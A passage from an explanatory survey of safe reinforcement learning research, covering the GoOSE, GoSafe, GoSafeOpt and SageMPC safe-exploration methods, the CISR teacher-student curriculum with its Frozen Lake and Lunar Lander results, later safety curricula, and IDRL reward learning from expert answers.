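An old measurement at settings $x'$ is therefore strong evidence about settings $x$ only if both the settings and the conditions are similar. Data from a light load still help predict what happens under a heavy one, but they get less weight.

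König and colleagues also reduced the computation that GoOSE needs. They replaced the constant $L$ with the slope that the Gaussian process predicts and stopped computing the full optimistic set. They offer no new proof for the modified algorithm, so the evidence for its safety is experimental. The designer must also supply at least one safe controller for every condition that may arise.

König and colleagues compared GoOSE with a baseline, constrained Bayesian optimization, which may break limits while learning where they lie. They made this comparison only in simulation, with ten runs of each method under constant conditions. Both methods found equally good settings. The baseline needed a median of 18 iterations and broke a limit in 27.8% of them, sometimes by a wide margin, while GoOSE needed a median of 35.5 and broke no limits. GoOSE also broke none in ten simulated runs in which the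 drive's moment of inertia suddenly doubled and later returned to normal, or in ten runs in which the damping rose slowly.

They tested GoOSE on the real drive but did not test the baseline there. They first changed one of the controller's fixed gains every 50 iterations, using five values in total. GoOSE did not converge in the 50 iterations at the first value, but it needed only 16 at the last because it could reuse what it had learned. Then they wrapped elastic bands around the axis to increase friction. The position error rose, then returned close to its earlier level within ten iterations. The drive stayed within both limits throughout.

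In an appendix, the researchers tested the method without the task parameter. In simulation, a heavier load made aggressive settings safe. When the load dropped again, the learner still treated those settings as safe and broke both limits several times. The real drive stayed stable, but some of the settings the learner tried broke a limit. So the method is safe only if someone has foreseen which condition will change and can measure it. If a bearing wore out unnoticed, the learner could fail as it did in these tests.

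### Crossing the gap between safe regions

SafeOpt and related methods expand the set of controller settings known to be safe outward from its edge. If unsafe settings separate two groups of safe ones, the learner cannot leave the group it started in, even though the other may contain the best setting.

A robot has an option that the walker lacks. A bad controller usually takes a moment to cause damage, so the robot can try it and switch it off in time. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, with Turchetta as third of four authors, turned this into an algorithm with three stages:

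1. The learner explores the safe settings around the starting one, as SafeOpt does.
2. It starts the robot from other positions and speeds, to learn from which states each controller can keep it safe. These controllers become backups.
3. It tries settings that may be unsafe and monitors the robot. If the robot reaches the edge of the states for which a backup exists, the backup takes over.

A setting that gets through the third stage without a switch is safe, and the learner starts exploring around it.

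Unlike SafeMPC, GoSafe learns backups beyond the starting set and needs no model of the robot's motion. Baumann and colleagues proved that it has the same kind of safety guarantee as SafeOpt. They also proved that it finds the best safe setting overall, but only if the robot stays among states with a known backup while using that setting. If the best setting makes the robot swing widely before it settles, the backup interrupts it every time.

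They tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, tuning two controller parameters. The first stage took 20 experiments and the second took 100. Most experiments in the third stage ended with a switch to the backup, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region containing a slightly better controller than any in the first. The pole never fell. SafeOpt could not leave the first region. A third method, which does not penalize failures, found a similar optimum in 28 experiments with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 experiments with 7 failures in another.

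GoSafe therefore used well over 100 extra experiments to improve slightly on SafeOpt. That isn't worthwhile on a small pendulum, where a fall does little damage. It could be worthwhile on an expensive robot, but the second stage becomes impractical there because it searches a grid of states, which is already difficult with four state variables.

*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removed that stage. Whenever a safe controller runs, the algorithm records every state the robot passes through. The robot's behaviour after a given state depends only on that state and the controller, so if the rest of the run was safe, the same controller would be safe for any later run that reaches that state. Each ordinary experiment therefore provides a series of backups without extra experiments, however many joints the robot has.

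The robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the proof requires further assumptions. The designer has to know how far the robot can move between two measurements and how quickly safety can change from one controller setting to the next. The constraint must also apply at each moment, as a minimum distance from an obstacle does. A limit on total wear would not qualify, because the runs before and after a switch could each stay within the limit but exceed it together.

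Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt in simulation and on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint robot arm that had to follow a path. They report that GoSafeOpt performed considerably better than SafeOpt. They could not compare it with GoSafe, which cannot handle a system of this size. They published the final version of the paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in July 2023. Of all these experiments, the one on the arm comes closest to the robots that the early methods were meant for.

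### A guarantee of full exploration

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt tune a controller for one task that always starts from the same state. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), Prajapat, Köhler, Turchetta and colleagues returned to the rover's problem of exploring unknown terrain and replaced the jumps between cells with realistic motion. As in SafeMDP, the system measures a location only if it has a safe way there and back.

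They proved safety and completeness for such a robot. The limit on the number of measurements no longer depends on how finely the designer divides the map. The robot can also travel to any safely reachable point whose interval is at least as wide as the chosen accuracy $\epsilon$, so it can pick a convenient one and no longer has to go to the most uncertain useful point.

The intervals themselves are far narrower than those in the SafeMDP proof. The 2024 paper uses a formula that the 2017 paper had already adopted:

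$$\sqrt{\beta_n}=B+4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/p)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $B$ and $\gamma_n$ are roughness and information, as in the SafeMDP formula. With $B=1$, $\sigma=0.1$, $\gamma_n=1$ and $p=0.01$, the intervals reach about 2 standard deviations in each direction, compared with 171 in the SafeMDP example. So the fixed values of 2 and 3 in the experiments are less arbitrary than they seemed, if the noise is low and $B$ is small. A designer who has no idea how large $B$ is cannot tell whether this applies, unless a method like that of Tokmak and colleagues can estimate $B$ from data.

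Full exploration is impossible for some machines. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn in only one direction, with an obstacle somewhere on its path. The pendulum has to come close to the obstacle to locate it, and then it cannot turn back. Their theorem excludes such systems, but it covers many cars, wheeled robots and drones.

SageMPC, the algorithm built on this theory, can head for a goal, as GoOSE does, and it replans after each measurement. Prajapat and colleagues tested it in simulations of a simple wheeled vehicle and of a car among unknown obstacles. The theorem assumes that the robot's motion is fully known and only the terrain is uncertain, whereas the 2018 paper assumed known constraints and partly unknown motion. Neither proof covers a real car on an icy road, which would face both kinds of uncertainty at once.

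## How can a supervisor help a learner stay safe and learn the right goal?

A supervisor can rescue the learner from danger and answer questions about what it should achieve. In 2020, Turchetta and colleagues automated the rescues with a method called CISR. In a simulated moon landing, CISR cut accidents during training from 1,228.8 per learner to 1.6, but the researchers had to design the rescues. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for learning from answers to questions about the goal. It usually found better policies than competing methods did from the same number of answers, but it took far more computing time, and a program supplied all the answers.

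### Rescues instead of smoothness

Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement learning (CISR, pronounced "Caesar") drops SafeMDP's smoothness assumption, which does not hold in driving. In CISR, a teacher program supervises a student program the way a parent teaches a child to ride a bicycle. The child has a poor sense of what is dangerous, so the parent fits training wheels, later runs alongside ready to catch the child, and finally leaves only knee and elbow pads. The child moves to the next stage after riding well enough in the current one.

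The student's task is a constrained MDP, in which the agent must also keep some cost below a limit. Here the cost is the number of visits to a set of unsafe states $D$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{1}(s_t\in D)\Big]\le\kappa$$

A run ends as soon as the student enters an unsafe state, so the student can fail at most once per run. The constraint therefore means that the probability of failure must not exceed $\kappa$.

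An intervention consists of a set of trigger states $D_i$ and a reset rule. When the student enters a trigger state, the teacher overrides its next action and uses the reset rule to move it to a safe state. For the bicycle, the teacher might step in when it tilts steeply and return it to an upright position.

The teacher can intervene only during training. Motion-capture equipment in a laboratory can keep a robot from hitting a wall, for example, but the robot must later work without it. During training, the student must therefore average at most $\tau_i$ rescues and $\kappa_i$ failures per run.

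Turchetta and colleagues proved two results about safety:

- **During training**, the student cannot fail if the trigger states shield every unsafe state. Each unsafe state must itself be a trigger state, and no single action may lead from outside the trigger set straight into an unsafe state. The teacher then always catches the student first, however badly it behaves.
- **After training**, the student meets the original limit if it kept within both training limits and $\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa$.

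The second result holds because runs with and without the teacher are the same until the first rescue. At worst, every run that would have needed a rescue ends in failure without the teacher. Suppose the task allows failure in 5% of runs. If a student with a teacher needs 0.04 rescues per run on average and fails in 1% of runs, it would fail in at most 5% of runs alone, so it can safely continue without the teacher.

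### How the teacher improves

If every intervention keeps the student safe, the teacher can focus on finding the order of interventions that helps the student learn best. Its curriculum policy is a short sequence of interventions with two thresholds for each switch. The student moves to the next intervention once its average reward is high enough and it needs few enough rescues. A policy with $K$ switches has $K+1$ interventions and $2K$ thresholds, for a total of $3K+1$ parameters.

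Each test of a curriculum requires training a student from start to finish, so the teacher can run only a few tests and chooses them with Bayesian optimization. After each test, it records the student's final performance and updates a Gaussian process that predicts this performance from the curriculum's parameters. The next student gets the curriculum with the highest optimistic estimate of final performance. This teacher uses what it learned from previous students, while earlier curriculum methods had to start over with each one.

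The students use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a penalty for rescues and failures. The penalty grows while a student exceeds its limits. A student keeps its policy and its estimates of future reward at each switch.

### Frozen Lake: soft resets, then hard ones

In the first experiment, the student must cross a 10 by 10 map to a goal without falling into a lake. Because the ice is slippery, the student moves in the intended direction only 80% of the time and slides sideways otherwise. It sees the whole map but not the trigger states.

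The teacher had three interventions. Two were soft resets, which put the student back where it had been one step earlier. One soft reset triggered when the student was one cell from a lake, and the other triggered at two cells. The third intervention was a hard reset, which triggered at one cell from a lake and sent the student back to the start.

To tune the curriculum, Turchetta and colleagues trained 30 students, 10 under random curricula and 20 under curricula chosen by optimization. They then trained 10 new students under each policy and tested them without a teacher. The table gives averages over three repetitions of the whole procedure.

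| Training | Success without a teacher | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset, one cell away | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset, two cells away | 82.7% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,075.6 |
| Earlier curriculum method | 57.4% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |

Used alone, the hard reset kept sending students back to the start, so they never explored far enough to find the goal. Soft resets let them find it, but also let them recover from mistakes that would be fatal without a teacher, so their performance stopped improving. The optimized curriculum began with a soft reset and switched to the hard one after the student had learned to reach the goal. By then the student could cope with the hard reset, which was closer to the real task.

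### Lunar Lander: far fewer accidents, similar landings

In the second experiment, the student lands a spacecraft on rugged ground that changes in every run. Only the landing pad is always flat. The student knows the spacecraft's coordinates but not its distance from the ground, so it can count on landing safely only on the pad.

Two interventions kept the craft within a funnel above the pad, one narrow and one wide. If the craft left the funnel, or approached the pad too fast or at too steep an angle, the teacher moved it to a safe position and stopped its motion. The narrow funnel made the task easier to learn but kept the student from exploring much of the space. The wide funnel was closer to the real task but slowed learning. Students who trained only in the narrow funnel later landed successfully in 72.4% of runs, and those who trained only in the wide one in 81.4%. Students who followed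 the optimized curriculum, which went from narrow to wide, landed successfully in 88.4%.

Turchetta and colleagues also applied this curriculum, without retuning it, to students with noisy position sensors and to students whose neural networks had one hidden layer instead of two.

| Student | Training | Successful landings | Failures in tests | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Curriculum | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
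| Standard | No teacher | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |
| Noisy sensors | Curriculum | 86.7% | 10.5% | 2.95 |
| Noisy sensors | No teacher | 85.5% | 11.8% | 1,651.9 |
| Smaller network | Curriculum | 92.2% | 6.6% | 2.2 |
| Smaller network | No teacher | 92.4% | 6.1% | 1,368.1 |

The curriculum transferred well to students with noisy sensors or a smaller network. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three separately tuned teachers, students with noisy sensors landed successfully in 83.4% of runs, compared with 86.0% without a teacher. Students with the smaller network succeeded in 92.1% of runs with a teacher and 94.5% without one. However, the students with noisy sensors trained for a third longer than the standard ones, and the teacher still had exact position readings when it rescued them.

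### How safe was the training really?

Having a teacher made training much safer but did not do the same for the trained students. The lander failed in 10.5% of its tests, which is too high for practical use, although students without a teacher did little better. The proof about safety after training covers only students that keep within their limits, and a penalty encourages this but does not guarantee it.

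The figure of 1.6 failures also excludes those that occurred while tuning the teacher. For Lunar Lander, the researchers tried 14 curricula on ten students each. If those 140 students had one to four accidents each, the total would be a few hundred, still fewer than a single student had without a teacher. But tuning also required a final score for every student. CISR allows scoring under a safe intervention, but in the experiments Turchetta and colleagues scored the final policies in the original environment, where nothing could rescue the students. Crashes in those tests do not count as training failures, though on real hardware they would still wreck the machine.

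All four reviewers of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues supported acceptance after discussion, though each had at least minor concerns. NeurIPS selected the paper for a spotlight presentation. The reviewers were more impressed by the framework than by the experiments, which were small and run entirely in simulation.

The most serious objection to the paper by Turchetta and colleagues concerned its interventions. One reviewer asked how a designer could shield every unsafe state without knowing how the system moves. In the published paper, Turchetta and colleagues concede that the designer may need approximate knowledge of the dynamics near the danger. They cite systems that prevent aircraft from stalling or colliding as evidence that near-perfect rescues exist. That is a fair reply for aircraft, where engineers have spent decades on the problem, but it does not help with a new machine.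 The reviewer also likened resets like those in Lunar Lander to teleportation, and they are unrealistic, since no real controller could stop a falling spacecraft instantly.

The same reviewer doubted the proof about safety after training, because an unsafe state might lie outside the trigger set. In the published version, the separate limit on failures covers that case. The reviewer wrote that the authors' reply had resolved most of the concerns, but still wanted a test with more interventions.

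Another reviewer suspected that a simple rule, such as switching at regular intervals, might work as well as the optimized curriculum. This is plausible for Lunar Lander, where two interventions and one switch allow only four sequences. The authors responded by adding a comparison with an earlier curriculum method, which had reached 57.4% on Frozen Lake. The reviewer welcomed the comparison but pointed out that it did not show whether most curricula would have done just as well.

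### Later safety curricula

Several later methods use a curriculum without the rescues or the many students. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes CISR's safety problem as less general than the standard one. Its method changes the learner's safety budget during training, using rules of thumb instead of a teacher trained in advance.

In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) change the task. For example, a learner driver might begin on a road without cars or pedestrians. Their algorithm, SCG, first chooses tasks in which the learner incurs little cost, then tasks in which it earns a high reward, and finally moves toward the target tasks while monitoring both cost and reward.

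They show why the order matters with a maze in which a hazardous area lies between the start and the target goals. An ordinary curriculum gradually moves the goal toward the target, which puts it on top of the hazards. The learner must then either cross them or give up. SCG moves most of the goals around the hazards.

Koprulu and colleagues report that SCG had the fewest constraint violations of the methods they compared and reached optimal performance. Violations can still happen, however. SCG is easier to apply than CISR because it does not have to control the learner's movements, but someone must be able to set up easier versions of the task. An earlier version of the paper, *Prioritizing safety via curriculum learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2024), lists five existing curriculum methods and three simpler baselines for comparison. CISR is not among them, so those experiments do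 not show whether SCG or CISR is safer.

*Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) criticized CISR for training many students to help one. Toonen and Simão's curriculum is a series of hand-made tasks, and each learner moves to the next task after enough successful rounds with a low expected cost. They report fewer violations with little loss in performance.

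Toonen and Simão also object that CISR treats only unrecoverable states as unsafe. The 2020 paper lets the designer choose any set of unsafe states, not only unrecoverable ones, but entering one ends the run. CISR therefore cannot represent small undesirable effects that add up, such as energy use. Toonen and Simão's formulation is better for those.

Other recent work uses related ideas. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a teacher policy steps in during early training and gradually withdraws, because too much help can limit the student's final performance. Frozen Lake's soft resets had the same drawback. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that generates training scenarios in a sequence meant to improve a policy's probabilistic safety guarantees.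 In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025), Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla gradually tighten the constraints during training. They apply this to language models to shorten the reasoning the models write before answering.

### Asking what the goal is

In CISR, the designer decides which outcomes are harmful and what earns a reward. If that objective is wrong, careful exploration cannot correct it, a problem that Berkenkamp set aside. A robot has to ask its owner what they would like for lunch, because it cannot measure this the way it can measure how slippery a floor is.

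Answering such questions takes an expert's time. Most earlier methods selected questions to make the whole reward estimate more accurate. Information directed reward learning (IDRL), the method of Lindner and colleagues, selects only the questions the agent needs answered to choose between policies.

In one example, a robot collects food and can take only four steps. It does not know how much its owner likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the owner's taste for those two foods cannot affect which route is better. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

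IDRL applies this reasoning to larger problems. It uses a probabilistic model of the reward, such as a Gaussian process. The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi)=\sum_s f^\pi(s)\,r(s),$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward in state $s$ and $f^\pi(s)$ is how often the policy is expected to visit that state, with later visits counting for less. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It draws several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, and finds a good policy for each.
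2. From these policies it picks the pair, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question $q$ whose answer $y$ should reveal most about that difference:

$$q^*=\arg\max_q\ I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,(q,y)\big)$$

4. It updates the reward model with the answer.

Here $I$ is the information gain, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty. With a Gaussian process, the best question is the one that leaves the smallest variance in the difference. States cancel out if both policies visit them equally often, as with the cherry. The learner can ask for the reward of a single state, a rating of a short clip of behavior, or a comparison between two clips.

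Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on grid worlds, a driving simulator and simulated robots. IDRL's gains were clearest when a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at an unknown goal. They measured regret, the gap in total reward between the learned policy and one trained on the true reward. After 20 questions, the regret of a swimming robot was 2.4 with IDRL and at least 11.8 with the three other methods, and that of a four-legged robot was 2.2 with IDRL and at least 15 with the others. IDRL concentrated its questions on the places that the current policies would visit, while the other methods spread theirs along the whole corridor.

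The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In the driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than a method that seeks information about the reward in general. The largest experiment used neural networks, eight standard robot tasks and 1,400 clip comparisons. IDRL learned faster on average, but on a few tasks, including a running robot called HalfCheetah, it did worse than choosing questions at random.

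The savings also took a lot of computing. In the corridor tasks, IDRL ran for about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods, because it kept searching for new candidate policies. When it searched only once, at the beginning, the time fell to between 10 and 20 hours. The regret rose to 7.6 for the swimming robot and 12 for the four-legged one, which was still lower than with the other methods. A day or two of computing is worthwhile if it saves a surgeon's time, but may not be if anyone can answer the questions.

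In every experiment, a program answered the questions using the true reward function. People get tired, contradict themselves and misunderstand questions, so the savings with human experts could be smaller.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be suitable when the reward model will be used in other environments. The food-collecting robot never asks about the pear, so it would not know whether to pick one up in a kitchen where it could reach one. They also assume that the agent can try things out easily and that only the expert's answers are hard to get. A physical robot could cause damage by trying things out before it had asked the expert about them.
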